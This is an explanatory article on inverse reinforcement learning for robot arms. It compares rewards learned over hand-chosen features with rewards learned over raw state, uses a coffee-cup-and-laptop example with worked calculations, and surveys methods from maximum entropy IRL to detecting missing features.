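# Learning reward features instead of learning rewards from raw state in inverse reinforcement learning

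## What does a robot infer when it infers a reward?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function from behaviour, assuming the behaviour is approximately optimal for that reward. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer writes the reward function and an algorithm searches for behaviour that maximises it. In robotics, IRL lets a person show a robot what a task requires without writing a formula for it.

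The inferred reward can be a function of everything the robot receives about its surroundings, down to the position of each joint, or of features, a few quantities that summarise what matters in the task. Early IRL relied on features that engineers chose by hand. Deep IRL, which represents the reward with a neural network, usually takes everything the robot receives as input. In a later line of research, people teach the robot the features first and then the reward. The choice of inputs affects how much a person has to demonstrate and what the robot does in situations that nobody demonstrated.

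A robot arm carries a cup of coffee across a table with a laptop on it. The shortest route passes over the laptop, but the owner does not want the cup there. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (Bobu, Wiggert et al., 2022) uses this scene as its running example. A *state*, written s, describes the situation at one moment, here the positions of the arm, cup and laptop. A *trajectory*, written τ, is the sequence of states and actions from picking the cup up to putting it down. A *policy* is a rule that gives an action for every state. A *reward* is a function that assigns a number to each state. The reward of a trajectory is the sum over its states, and a higher sum means a better way of doing the task.

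The owner can give evidence about the reward in two ways. In a *demonstration*, she performs the whole task herself, for instance by guiding the arm around the laptop while its motors only cancel gravity. In a *correction*, she lets the robot work and pushes the arm when it heads for the laptop. Robots traditionally treated such a push as a disturbance and returned to their old path once the person let go. Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction*, argued that the push is evidence that the robot's reward is wrong. In their user study, which included a laptop-avoidance task, people spent less effort and time pushing a robot that learned from corrections than one that returned to its old path.

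### Why not copy the actions?

Copying the owner would be simpler than inferring a reward. Behaviour cloning uses regression to fit a policy to the demonstrations, with states as inputs and the owner's actions as outputs, without using a reward. Its standard weakness, as Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026) explain in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, is that small errors accumulate during execution. The arm drifts into states that the demonstrations rarely or never covered, where the policy's output is poor, so it drifts further.

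A second weakness, which matters more for the coffee, is that a learned policy can fail when the scene changes. Suppose the owner moves the laptop to the other side of the table. A policy fitted to demonstrations with the laptop on the left may keep swinging the cup to the right, which is now directly over the keyboard. A reward that penalises closeness to the laptop is still correct after the move, and a planner can optimise it again for the new arrangement. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, took from reinforcement learning the premise that the reward is "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". Arora and Doshi (2018) point out in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that even a change in how noisy the effects of actions are can make a learned policy unusable, whereas the reward still applies and at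 most needs extending to new states.

*Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) provides evidence for this from outside robotics. The researchers collected over 100,000 miles of GPS traces from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh and inferred one reward from trips with many different destinations. They then optimised that reward to predict the routes of 7,403 held-out trips. The predicted routes shared 78.8% of their distance with the routes the drivers took, against 72.4% for a model that assumes drivers take the fastest route. The gain is modest, and the test changed only the origins and destinations, not the road network.

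The argument for rewards also relies on IRL's assumption that some reward, used for planning in the new environment, would produce the behaviour the person wants there. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) states this assumption explicitly. The inference also has to find that reward, although several rewards can fit the same behaviour. Demonstrations in one fixed environment only partly determine the reward, so Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) write in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a reward can transfer "in principle".

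### Features and raw state

A *feature* is a function φ that maps a state to one number expressing an aspect of the task. Closeness to the laptop is a feature. It might equal 1 when the cup is directly above the laptop and fall to 0 at some horizontal distance. Summing a feature over the states of a trajectory gives its total, Φ(τ) = Σ φ(s). With several features, Φ(τ) is a list of totals, and the most common form of reward is a weighted sum of them:

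R(τ) = θᵀΦ(τ) = θ₁Φ₁(τ) + θ₂Φ₂(τ) + …

The numbers θ are the reward weights. A large negative weight on closeness makes the robot keep the cup away from the laptop, and a weight of zero means that closeness makes no difference. Once the features are fixed, the robot only has to infer the weights. The taxi study used 22 features, such as miles of each type of road and the number of hard left turns. Arora and Doshi describe a helicopter project that inferred an expert pilot's preferences across 24 features. The linear form is still standard. Villin and colleagues, for example, assume it and also assume that the learner knows the feature function beforehand.

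The alternative is a reward over *raw state*, the full unprocessed description that the robot receives. In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2020), the raw state for a robot arm was 27 coordinates for the positions of the joints and the objects, plus a rotation matrix for the arm's hand. The paper's laptop feature reduced all of this to one number, which depended on the horizontal distance between hand and laptop up to 0.3 metres, so passing over the laptop counted at any height.

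A weighted sum of the 27 coordinates could not express the same reward, because distance is not a linear function of coordinates. Learning a reward from raw state therefore requires a more flexible function, in practice a neural network, which has to learn from whole trajectories both that the offset between hand and laptop matters and how much it matters. If the distance is supplied as a feature, only how much it matters is left to learn. *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2015), an early paper on neural-network rewards, acknowledges that the older, feature-based approach generalises better than mapping states directly to rewards, and that its rewards carry over between scenarios that share the same features.

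### From behaviour to weights

To get from a demonstration to weights, the robot needs a model of how the owner's preferences shape what she does. Assuming that she acts optimally is too strict. Her hand shakes and her detour is a little too wide, and a model that allowed only perfect trajectories would have to rule out the right reward at the first wobble. The usual assumption is the *noisily rational* model, also called the Boltzmann model, in which a person chooses a trajectory with probability proportional to the exponential of its reward:

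P(τ | θ) = exp(βR(τ)) / Σ exp(βR(τ′))

The sum in the denominator runs over every trajectory τ′ the person could have chosen, and becomes an integral for continuous motion. The parameter β sets how closely the person's choices follow reward. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and as β approaches infinity her choices become optimal. At β = 1, one extra unit of reward makes a trajectory about 2.7 times as probable. Some methods estimate β to detect a missing feature. Maximum entropy IRL fixes β at 1, and the formulas that follow use the same value.

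Ziebart and colleagues derived the same formula in a different way. They looked for a probability distribution over trajectories whose average feature totals match those of the demonstrations. Many distributions meet this condition, and some make particular trajectories more likely without any basis in the features. The maximum-entropy distribution is the one that avoids this, and it has the same exponential form.

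Fitting the weights then means choosing θ so that the observed demonstrations are as probable as possible. For n demonstrations the log-likelihood is

L(θ) = Σ R(τ) − n log Σ exp(R(τ′)),

where the first sum covers the demonstrations and the second covers all possible trajectories. The first term grows when the demonstrated trajectories earn more reward. The second subtracts for reward that goes to any trajectory at all, so raising the reward everywhere by the same amount gains nothing.

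For a linear reward the gradient is short. Differentiating R(τ) = θᵀΦ(τ) with respect to θ leaves Φ(τ). Differentiating the logarithm leaves Σ Φ(τ′)exp(R(τ′)) / Σ exp(R(τ′)), which is each trajectory's feature totals weighted by that trajectory's probability, in other words the expected totals under the current reward. Dividing by n gives

gradient = (average Φ in the demonstrations) − (expected Φ under the current θ),

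and each update moves the weights a step of size α in that direction: θ ← θ + α × gradient. If the demonstrations show less of a feature than the current reward predicts, its weight falls; if they show more, it rises. Bobu and colleagues print this step with a minus sign, which suits a cost to be minimised; for a reward to be maximised the sign is plus. For a real arm nobody can sum over all trajectories, so Bobu and colleagues estimate the expected totals from a sample of trajectories that score well under the current reward.

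### One update by hand

Suppose the robot has only two possible routes and two features, closeness to the laptop and length, where length adds 1 for every state. The route over the laptop has four states with closeness 0, 1, 1 and 0, so its feature totals are (2, 4). The route around it has five states, all with closeness 0, so its totals are (0, 5). The robot starts with weights θ = (0, −1), so it prefers shorter trajectories and ignores the laptop.

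Under these weights, the routes have rewards of −4 and −5, and the noisily rational model gives them probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27. The expected totals are 0.73 × (2, 4) + 0.27 × (0, 5) = (1.46, 4.27). The owner demonstrates the route around the laptop, which has totals (0, 5). The gradient is (0, 5) − (1.46, 4.27) = (−1.46, +0.73), and a step of α = 0.5 changes the weights to about (−0.73, −0.63).

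| Route | Closeness total | Length total | Reward before | Probability before | Reward after | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over the laptop | 2 | 4 | −4 | 0.73 | −4.00 | 0.30 |
| Around the laptop | 0 | 5 | −5 | 0.27 | −3.17 | 0.70 |

One demonstration has made the detour the more probable route. Both weights changed because the owner's route was longer than the predicted one and stayed further from the laptop. Length still counts against a trajectory, but less than before.

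A correction works in nearly the same way. Bajcsy and colleagues take the push at one moment, spread it smoothly along the rest of the planned trajectory, and treat the deformed result as the trajectory the person intended. The update subtracts the feature totals of the robot's own plan, rather than an average over all trajectories, from those of the deformed trajectory. If the owner's push turns the route over the laptop into the route around it, the difference is (0, 5) − (2, 4) = (−2, +1), and the same step size gives weights of (−1, −0.5).

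With repeated demonstrations, the updates continue until the expected totals match the demonstrated ones. If the owner goes around the laptop nine times out of ten, the weights settle at values that give that route a probability of 0.9. Matching the totals is useful even if the weights are not the owner's true ones. Abbeel and Ng proved that if the true reward is a weighted sum of the features, two ways of behaving with equal expected totals earn equal reward, whatever the true weights are.

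### What the choice of features decides

That proof depends on its first condition. Suppose the example is repeated without closeness, so that length is the robot's only feature. The routes have the same starting probabilities as before, the gradient is +0.73, and the weight on length rises from −1 to about −0.63. Further demonstrations of the detour keep raising the weight until it is positive and the robot prefers longer routes. This reward reproduces the owner's behaviour on the original table, but if the laptop is under the longer route, the robot carries the coffee over it. If the two routes had been equally long, the gradient would have been zero and the robot would have learned nothing from the demonstration.

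Neither more demonstrations nor a better way of combining the features can fix this. Any function of the features, whether a weighted sum or a neural network, gives the same reward to two states with identical feature values, as Bobu and colleagues note about feature-based rewards in general. Keeping a probability distribution over possible weights does not help either. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) points out that such methods estimate which of the available rewards is correct without checking whether any of them is. A reward over raw state does not have this limitation if the state includes the laptop's position, but the network then has to learn closeness by itself.

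The harm from a missing feature depends on how much the person cares about it. Abbeel and Ng showed that when the features capture the true reward except for some leftover term, the learned behaviour falls short of the expert's by at most an amount proportional to the largest value of that term in any state. This bound is reassuring if the features miss only a slight preference for smooth motion, but not for the laptop's owner, because the leftover term is the reason she gave a demonstration.

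## Why is it hard to recover a reward from raw state?

A reward over raw state can express the owner's wish to keep coffee away from her laptop, but it can also express many other wishes that fit her demonstrations equally well, and the robot has to choose one. This problem predates neural-network rewards. In *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) characterised the set of all rewards for which an observed policy is optimal and found that it is large, a difficulty they called *degeneracy*. The set always includes a reward of zero in every state, because every behaviour is equally good under that reward. They suggested picking a reward that separates the observed policy as sharply as possible from worse ones.

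The noisily rational model disposes of the all-zero reward. That reward makes every route equally probable, which fits badly if the owner keeps taking the same one. Other ambiguities survive. Take any function h of the state and add h(next state) − h(current state) to the reward at each step. Along a trajectory through s₀, s₁ and s₂, the additions come to

[h(s₁) − h(s₀)] + [h(s₂) − h(s₁)] = h(s₂) − h(s₀).

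The intermediate terms cancel, so two trajectories with the same start and end gain the same amount, and their relative probabilities stay the same whatever h is. Engineers deliberately add such terms, a practice called *reward shaping*, because they can speed up reinforcement learning. In IRL, however, they make the original reward harder to recover. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) explain in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a method given only optimal behaviour cannot in general tell a shaped reward from the original unless something restricts the rewards it may learn.

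More demonstrations of the same kind would not remove this ambiguity. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar et al., 2026) distinguishes it from the uncertainty caused by having few demonstrations. A household robot faces both, and having few demonstrations is enough to make it carry coffee over a keyboard.

### Three demonstrations, two rewards

Suppose the laptop stands on the left of the table and the owner demonstrates the task three times, always by the right-hand route. Only two routes exist, and the robot considers two rewards. The laptop reward is "minus closeness to the laptop". The side reward is "minus being on the left". While the laptop is on the left, both rewards give the left-hand route −1 and the right-hand route 0. With β = 1, each demonstration therefore has the same probability under either reward:

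exp(0) / (exp(0) + exp(−1)) = 1 / 1.37 = 0.73.

All three together have probability 0.73³ = 0.39, again under either reward. Then the owner moves the laptop to the right.

| | Laptop reward | Side reward |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of each demonstration, laptop on the left | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Probability of all three demonstrations | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| Better route once the laptop is on the right | Left | Right |
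| Probability of one further demonstration, by the left-hand route | 0.73 | 0.27 |

A robot that learned the side reward now carries the cup straight over the laptop. One demonstration in the new arrangement favours the laptop reward by a factor of 0.73 / 0.27, or about 2.7. If the robot started with even odds, that demonstration raises the probability of the laptop reward to 73%, and three such demonstrations would raise it to 95%. A hundred more demonstrations with the laptop on the left would instead leave the odds even.

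The demonstrations therefore need to separate the feature that matters from those that happen to coincide with it. Being on the left is only spuriously correlated with the reward here, and moving the laptop shows this. But if a lamp always stands beside the laptop and moves with it, "minus closeness to the lamp" fits the demonstrations in both arrangements, and only separating the two objects would rule it out.

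The robot also has more than two candidate rewards. A reward that puts weight w on closeness to the laptop and 1 − w on being on the left gives the demonstrations the same 0.73 for every w between 0 and 1. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* proposes averaging over the candidates in such sets. The average of the laptop reward and the side reward has w = ½. Once the laptop is on the right, this average gives both routes the same reward, so the robot has no basis for choosing between them. That is better than confidently choosing the wrong route, but it would hardly satisfy the owner.

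### What a network adds to the problem

Deep IRL maximises the same likelihood as the linear method, but a network has no feature totals to compare. Wulfmeier, Ondrúška and Posner, in *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, split the gradient into two factors and sum their product over the states:

gradient = Σ (demonstrated visits − expected visits) × (change in the network's output per change in its parameters).

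Only the first factor depends on what the owner did. It shows which states she visited more or less often than the current reward predicts, but not which part of the state was her reason for doing so.

In the laptop example, this signal amounts to "more reward on the right, less on the left". The network can fit this signal by making its output depend only on the hand's sideways position, or by computing the offset between hand and laptop and turning that into a distance. Both solutions fit the data equally well, but the first is a simpler function. The network has to learn which aspect of the state matters and how much weight to give it at the same time, from data that shows only their combined result. Bobu and colleagues add that one demonstration of avoiding the laptop could also have other explanations. For example, the owner may have happened to keep the cup upright, or may like curved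 trajectories.

Each extra dimension of the state adds more of these explanations, so Bobu and colleagues expect the robot to need more human input as the state grows. They describe their robot arm with 27 coordinates, but a single greyscale camera image of 84 × 84 pixels contains 7,056 numbers (*Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2026), and stacking several frames to show motion adds more.

If an engineer supplies both closeness to the laptop and being on the left as features, the tie remains, because the three demonstrations cannot separate the two weights. But a short feature set excludes most of the irrelevant explanations from the start. Such a set is hard to get, and for about a decade researchers tried to extract one from the demonstrations themselves.

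### Building features out of demonstrations

Ratliff, Bradley and colleagues (2007), in *Boosting Structured Prediction for Imitation Learning*, began with a path planner whose cost (a negative reward) was a weighted sum of given base features, and let the algorithm add features of its own. Each round runs as follows:

1. Fit the weights of the current features.
2. Plan the cheapest path, with a handicap on the human's path so that it has to win by a margin.
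3. Collect the base-feature values along the planned path and along the human's path, and train a classifier to tell them apart.
4. Apply the classifier to every cell of the map and add its output as a new feature.

The new feature raises the cost of the mistaken path and lowers the cost of the human's path. Because the feature is a classifier, it also applies to cells that neither path crossed.

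In one test, a person drew paths on an overhead photograph of terrain. The base features were the greyscale image, five blurred copies of it and a constant. No weighted sum of these makes a sensible cost map, and the linear planner went in nearly straight lines. The boosted planner matched the human paths well in a region outside the training area, and its first learned feature was largely a road detector. In a second test, the researchers used 301 examples from a person driving a large off-road robot. After a few rounds, the learned costs had a lower average loss than a system that engineers had tuned over weeks of field tests. The comparison slightly favors the method, since the learned system started from the engineers' feature maps.

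Boosting has no mechanism for ignoring irrelevant base features. *Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Popović and Koltun, 2010) addressed this with an algorithm that starts from a large collection of component features and builds logical conjunctions of the ones that matter to the demonstrated behaviour. The algorithm alternates between two steps. The optimisation step assigns a reward to each state, looking for values that make the demonstrations optimal and stay as close as possible to what the current features can express. The fitting step grows a decision tree over the component features to reproduce those values. Each leaf is a conjunction, such as "in the right lane and above a certain speed", and the leaves become the features for the next round.

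Levine and colleagues compared the two methods on a simulated highway with many distractor features. When the expert was a law-abiding driver, feature construction mispredicted 22.9% of the expert's choices, compared with 27.2% for boosting, 27.0% for the linear planner that boosting extends, and 42.7% for a random policy. The difference was clearer in average speed, which was 2.41 for the expert, 2.31 for the feature-construction policy, and 1.07 for the boosted policy, which soon slowed to the minimum. Levine and colleagues ran the competing algorithm themselves, but they tried to help it by restarting it from a single feature they knew to be relevant. The car then kept its speed but sometimes sped in the right lane, which the lawful expert did not do. Their explanation is that boosting compares only two paths at a time, whereas their optimisation step considers the whole state space.

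This method relied on components that somebody had made by hand. Bobu and colleagues note that it also needs discrete states, integer values for those components, and a reward that conjunctions can express. Choi and Kim (2013), in *Bayesian Nonparametric Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, also learned conjunctions of predefined features, using Bayesian inference. Conjunctions are an inefficient way to represent counts. Wulfmeier and colleagues built a grid world in which a cell's reward depends on how many of the nine cells in its neighbourhood are blue, and a method of this type would need 2⁹ = 512 conjunctions to describe it. Levine, Popović and Koltun (2011), in *Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes*, replaced conjunctions with a flexible nonlinear function and also estimated how relevant each feature was. Their method still took its features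 from the user, so for the coffee task someone would have had to think of the laptop in advance.

### Neural networks over the state

Wulfmeier and colleagues replaced these functions with a neural network. In each training round, the network assigns a reward to every cell of a grid, a planner solves for the best policy under those rewards, and a second calculation gives how often this policy would visit each cell. The difference between these visit counts and the demonstrated ones then passes back through the network as the error. They tested the network on Objectworld, a 32 × 32 grid scattered with coloured objects, using the distances to the nearest object of each colour as inputs. It matched the Gaussian-process method but needed more demonstrations. It also overfitted slightly more as the researchers added colours that didn't affect the reward. It clearly outperformed the older methods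 in the blue-cell world.

Those inputs were already the right features. In a further experiment, Wulfmeier and colleagues removed them and gave the network only a map of which object stood in which cell. The network had five layers, the first two with 3 × 3 convolutional filters that combine neighbouring cells, and had to learn the spatial features and the reward together. As in the coffee problem, it had to work out nearness to an object for itself. It succeeded, but it needed more demonstrations to approach the accuracy of the version with supplied features. Computer-generated experts provided as many as the experiment required. The method also assumes a regular grid and a known model of how actions change the state, so that the planner can solve the whole task in every round, but a seven-jointed arm provides neither the grid nor the model.

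*Guided Cost Learning* (Finn, Levine and Abbeel, 2016) removed the need for a known model. The robot learns the reward and the behaviour together. It attempts the task under the current reward, and the algorithm uses these attempts as the sample of alternative trajectories for estimating the sum in the denominator of the noisily rational model. The algorithm then updates the reward network, improves the robot's policy against the new reward, and repeats. To reduce the ambiguity, Finn and colleagues added two penalties. One discourages abrupt changes in cost along a trajectory. The other discourages costs that fail to drop steadily during a demonstration, which suits tasks where the robot must reach a target.

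On a real robot, with 25 to 30 human demonstrations for each task, the method learned to place a dish in a rack and to pour almonds into a cup. These results show what the learned reward is worth when the target moves:

| Task | Policy learned together with the reward at the new position | New policy trained on the finished reward |
|---|---|---|
| Placing a dish | 100% | 100% |
| Pouring almonds | 84.7% | 34% |

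On the pouring task, the robot usually succeeded if it ran IRL again for each cup position, using the demonstrations each time. When it kept only the reward and optimised it afresh, it failed two thirds of the time. Finn and colleagues conclude that for complex skills the learned rewards "explain the demonstrations only locally", and they suggest keeping the policy and discarding the reward. That is a sensible engineering choice, but it gives up the ability to reuse the reward in new situations, which was the reason for inferring one.

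The inputs were also less raw than the method's reputation suggests. For the dish task, the reward network received the gripper's position and velocity relative to the target, so the designers had already supplied the relevant offset. For the pouring task, it received the cup's position through visual features that a separate network had already learned from camera images. Finn and colleagues also tried to learn a reward directly from pixels, but report in a footnote that the problem was "too underdetermined to succeed".

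### Separating the reward from its surroundings

Adversarial IRL, the method of Fu and colleagues, targets reward shaping. A *discriminator* network learns to distinguish the expert's steps from the robot's own attempts, while reinforcement learning adjusts the robot's policy until the two are hard to tell apart. Inside the discriminator, the score of a step from state s to state s′ has the form

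g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s),

where γ is a discount factor just below 1. The terms in h have the form of reward shaping. They can absorb the part of the signal that depends on how the training environment works, which leaves g as the reward to keep. Fu and colleagues prove that g equals the true reward up to a constant if the environment is deterministic, if the true reward depends only on the state, and if the environment's states are linked in a certain way.

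The restriction to state matters because a reward over states and actions can store the consequences that actions had during training. In one experiment, the path to the goal of a maze went round the left side of a wall during training and round the right side in the test. Only adversarial IRL with a state-only reward reached the goal consistently. Rewards over states and actions led the agent back to the old path, which was now blocked. In another experiment, the researchers trained a simulated four-legged "ant" to run and then disabled two of its legs. With the state-only reward, it learned to crawl and scored 130.3 on average, well below the 315.5 it scored with the true reward but above the −58.8 scored by a policy copied from the intact ant.

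The maze resembles the laptop example, except that its goal stayed put when the wall moved, so a reward attached to a fixed place remained correct. On the coffee table, the reward depends on the laptop, which can move between tasks. The proof does not cover that case. It counts two states as linked if some third state can lead to either of them in one step, and it requires chains of such links between all states. If the laptop stays in place during the task, no state can lead both to one with the laptop on the left and to one with the laptop on the right. The two arrangements are therefore unconnected, and nothing the robot learns about one settles the reward in the other. Adversarial IRL takes raw state as input and resolves one source of ambiguity, but it still cannot distinguish the laptop reward from the side reward.

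### The case for raw state

Defenders of raw state have a good reply, which is that using features would require a designer to list every aspect of a task that any owner might care about. Bobu and colleagues, who favour features, agree that this is impossible for most real tasks. More demonstrations cannot make up for a missing feature, but in principle they can resolve the ambiguity of a raw-state reward. In the example, one demonstration with the laptop on the right began to do so, and theory supports the general point that demonstrations of the same reward in sufficiently different environments can determine it up to a constant. Wulfmeier and colleagues make a related argument that compressing images into features discards information the task may need.

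Recent theory also covers flexible functions. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) estimates the expert's policy and then the long-run value of actions, both with standard methods, and bounds the error in the reward by the errors of those two estimates. The guarantee does not depend on a particular network. However, it applies to a *normalised* reward, which means that someone must first impose a condition that picks out one of the rewards that fit the data, such as fixing the reward of one chosen action in every state. We have to assume that the owner's reward meets this condition, because we cannot test it with the data.

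IRL now works at a scale that was out of reach in 2007. Bajgar and colleagues cite its use for navigation in Google Maps worldwide and on self-driving vehicles in heavy traffic. Drivers produce demonstrations on all sorts of streets just by driving, so sufficiently varied data is easy to collect. But the owner of a robot arm has to supply each demonstration herself, and she is unlikely to rearrange her desk many times to rule out explanations of her behavior that she hasn't thought of.

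Bajgar and colleagues present the first Bayesian IRL method trained on raw pixels, which they tested on two Atari games. Bayesian methods keep a probability distribution over rewards, whereas most large-scale systems keep one best guess. Earlier Bayesian methods worked only on small problems, mainly because checking a candidate reward meant solving the whole task under it. Bajgar and colleagues instead train a network to estimate the *Q-value* of each action, which is the total reward to expect from taking it and acting optimally afterwards, together with the uncertainty of that estimate. They then compute the reward in one step, as the Q-value of the action minus the discounted value of the best action in the next state.

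For the three coffee demonstrations, a well-calibrated distribution would give equal probability to the laptop reward and the side reward. The robot could then act cautiously or ask for help. The method can also choose the starting state for the next demonstration that would most reduce its uncertainty, which here would mean asking the owner for a demonstration with the laptop on the right. This is probably the best way to handle the ambiguity while still using raw state, but it depends on the uncertainty being right in situations nobody has demonstrated. Bajgar and colleagues warn that their model learns only where it has data, and they recommend adding states from non-expert behaviour. The experiments test the accuracy of the distribution, the quality of the resulting behaviour and the usefulness of the queries, which is different from testing a reward after a change like the moved laptop.

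Robots that learn rewards from camera images still have trouble with such changes. Xu, Sun and colleagues (2026) report in *Beyond Pixels* that recent vision-based reward models tend to memorise the look of their training scenes and misjudge scenes that look different but mean the same. The models also need a lot of data, and one required over 200 hours of demonstrations for tasks such as folding a T-shirt.

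Xu and colleagues learn a reward from five demonstrations by using tracked 3D motion instead of raw pixels as its input. Existing vision models locate the gripper, the object and the target in the camera image and track points on them in three dimensions, in coordinates centred on the objects. A language model then writes a short program that computes progress from these motions, and a numerical search tunes its constants. On a real robot arm, the same reward worked for new positions, viewpoints and objects without retraining. The method needs few demonstrations because its input is narrow, but a person or an object detector has to select that input for each type of task by marking the relevant regions in a reference image. If neither marks the laptop, the program has no access to it, and the reward is missing that feature.

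## How can a robot tell that it lacks a feature?

A robot that lacks a feature still learns from every push, because the push changes the values of the features it does have, and the standard update turns those changes into new weights. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) describes a robot arm that reasons about its distance from the table but not about its distance from people. Its owner pushes the arm away from her body, which also brings it a little closer to the table. The robot infers that she wants it closer to the table and stays low for the rest of the trajectory. She then has to correct its height too, and the robot has learned nothing about what she wanted.

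The standard update doesn't check whether the person intended the changes the robot learns from. To address this, the robot can estimate β, which sets how closely her choices follow reward, instead of fixing it at 1. Her behaviour looks nearly optimal under some choice of weights if the robot's features can express what she wants, and close to random under all weights if they can't. Bobu and colleagues therefore treat β as the robot's *confidence*, a measure of how well its feature set explains her input.

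### Confidence in a demonstration

For demonstrations, the robot keeps a joint belief b(θ, β), which assigns a probability to every pair of weights and confidence. A demonstration τ changes the belief by Bayes' rule:

b′(θ, β) ∝ P(τ | θ, β) × b(θ, β).

Doubling all the weights in θ and halving β leaves every trajectory's probability unchanged, so β has no fixed meaning unless the length of θ is fixed. Bobu and colleagues therefore consider only weight vectors of length one.

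The two routes from the coffee example show how the belief changes. The route over the laptop has a closeness total of 2 and a length total of 4, while the detour has totals of 0 and 5. Suppose a robot knows only about length, gives it a weight of −1, and starts with equal belief in β = 0.01, 1 and 10. The probability of the detour is then 1/(1 + exp(β)), or 0.50, 0.27 and 0.00005 for the three values. A second robot knows only about closeness and gives it a weight of −1, so the probability of the detour is 1/(1 + exp(−2β)). The owner demonstrates the detour three times.

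| Belief after three detours | β = 0.01 | β = 1 | β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot that knows only length | 86% | 14% | 0% |
| Robot that knows closeness | 7% | 38% | 55% |

The robot concludes that it lacks a feature if the most probable β is below a threshold ε for every candidate θ. With ε = 0.1, the first robot reaches this conclusion and the second does not. But if the first robot could also consider a weight of +1 on length, it would confidently attribute the detours to a preference for long routes. Bobu and colleagues also excluded weights of the opposite sign in their experiments, for practical reasons.

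The right response to low confidence depends on the setting. The robot can stop and ask the owner what she meant, or disregard the input and carry on with its task. At β = 0 it disregards the input automatically, because a demonstration is then equally probable under all weights and does not change the belief about θ.

In their 2020 experiment, Bobu and colleagues asked 12 people to guide a seven-jointed Jaco arm holding a coffee cup from a cupboard shelf, across a laptop, to just above a table. The robot had three features: efficiency of motion, distance from the table and closeness to the laptop. Afterwards, the researchers computed the robot's belief over 19 weight vectors and nine values of β between 0.01 and 100, using 1,500 sampled trajectories in place of all possible ones.

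| What people tried to do | Could the features express it? | What the robot inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the cup away from the laptop | Yes | The right weights with high confidence from 10 of 12 demonstrations |
| Keep the cup away from their own body | No | No clear weights and low confidence, lower still with all 12 demonstrations |
| The same, from a different starting position | No | High confidence in "avoid the laptop" for routes that happened to avoid it, low confidence for the others |
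| Keep the cup close to the table | Yes | No clear answer from one demonstration, the right weights from all 12 |

The first two results match the method's predictions. In the third, the robot failed to detect that it lacked a feature. Some people's routes avoided both the laptop and their bodies, so the robot could explain those routes with a feature it already had, even though it was the wrong one. More demonstrations helped only because some participants took the direct path past the laptop. If the room had been arranged so that everyone's route avoided both, the robot's confidence would have stayed high.

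The table result is closer to a false alarm. The robot's feature summed the distance from the table over the whole trajectory, so the best demonstration lowers the cup to table height immediately and keeps it there. Most people lowered it gradually, which is smoother and more natural, and the robot treated this as noise. The robot's low confidence was arguably justified, though, because its feature did not quite match what people mean by keeping a cup close to a table.

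A low β can mean that the robot's feature set is poor or that its model of the person is poor, and Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that their approach cannot tell which. A clumsy owner, or one who systematically departs from the Boltzmann model, produces the same low β as an owner who cares about a feature the robot lacks.

The method also depends on having a small feature set. A neural network that computes reward from raw state can fit almost any single demonstration, so the robot would rarely have low confidence. Only a large and varied set of demonstrations could show that no single reward fits them all.

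### Confidence in a push

Corrections need a different calculation, because the robot has to respond while the owner's hand is still on the arm and a joint belief over many weights takes too long to update. Bobu and colleagues simplify the problem by assuming that she first decides what feature values she wants and then reaches them with as little effort as possible. Let a_H be her push and a_H* the smallest push that would have produced the same change in the features the robot knows. The probability of her push is then roughly proportional to

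β^(k/2) × exp(−βλ(‖a_H‖² − ‖a_H*‖²)),

where k is the number of dimensions of the push and λ sets how much effort counts. Taking the logarithm and setting its derivative with respect to β to zero gives the estimate

β̂ = k / (2λ(‖a_H‖² − ‖a_H*‖²)).

The term in brackets measures wasted effort. Suppose that height above the table is the only feature the robot knows, that only the vertical part of a push affects it, and that k/(2λ) equals 1. The owner gives the cup a push of size 5. If she pushes almost straight down, a purely vertical push of 4.9 would have changed the height as much, and β̂ = 1/(25 − 24.01), or about 1.0. If she pushes mostly sideways, a vertical push of 1 would have been enough, and β̂ = 1/(25 − 1), or about 0.04. People who want the cup lower would rarely push that way, so she probably wanted something else.

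To act on this number, the robot needs to know which values are typical of pushes it can explain. The researchers collected pushes whose purpose they knew and fitted one distribution of β̂ to those that a known feature explained and another to those that none did. The update then becomes

θ ← θ + α × q × (Φ of the deformed trajectory − Φ of the planned one),

where q lies between 0 and 1 and rises with the probability that the robot's features explain the push. At q = 1, this is the standard update of Bajcsy and colleagues. At q = 0, the robot complies with the push but learns nothing from it. Because people often disturb several features by accident, the robot computes β̂ separately for each one.

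For the calibration, 12 people each pushed the Jaco arm to change its distance from the table, its distance from the person or the angle of the cup, while the robot did no learning. Bobu and colleagues then varied which of these features the robot was supposed to know and recomputed its confidence, β̂, for the same recorded pushes. Confidence was significantly higher when the robot knew the feature the person was correcting (F(1,521) = 9.91, p = 0.0017). It was close to zero when the robot didn't know the feature, and higher on average but widely spread when it did, since some people push more accurately than others. Pushes meant to correct an unknown feature also changed the known features considerably, which is why a robot that learns from every push learns incorrectly.

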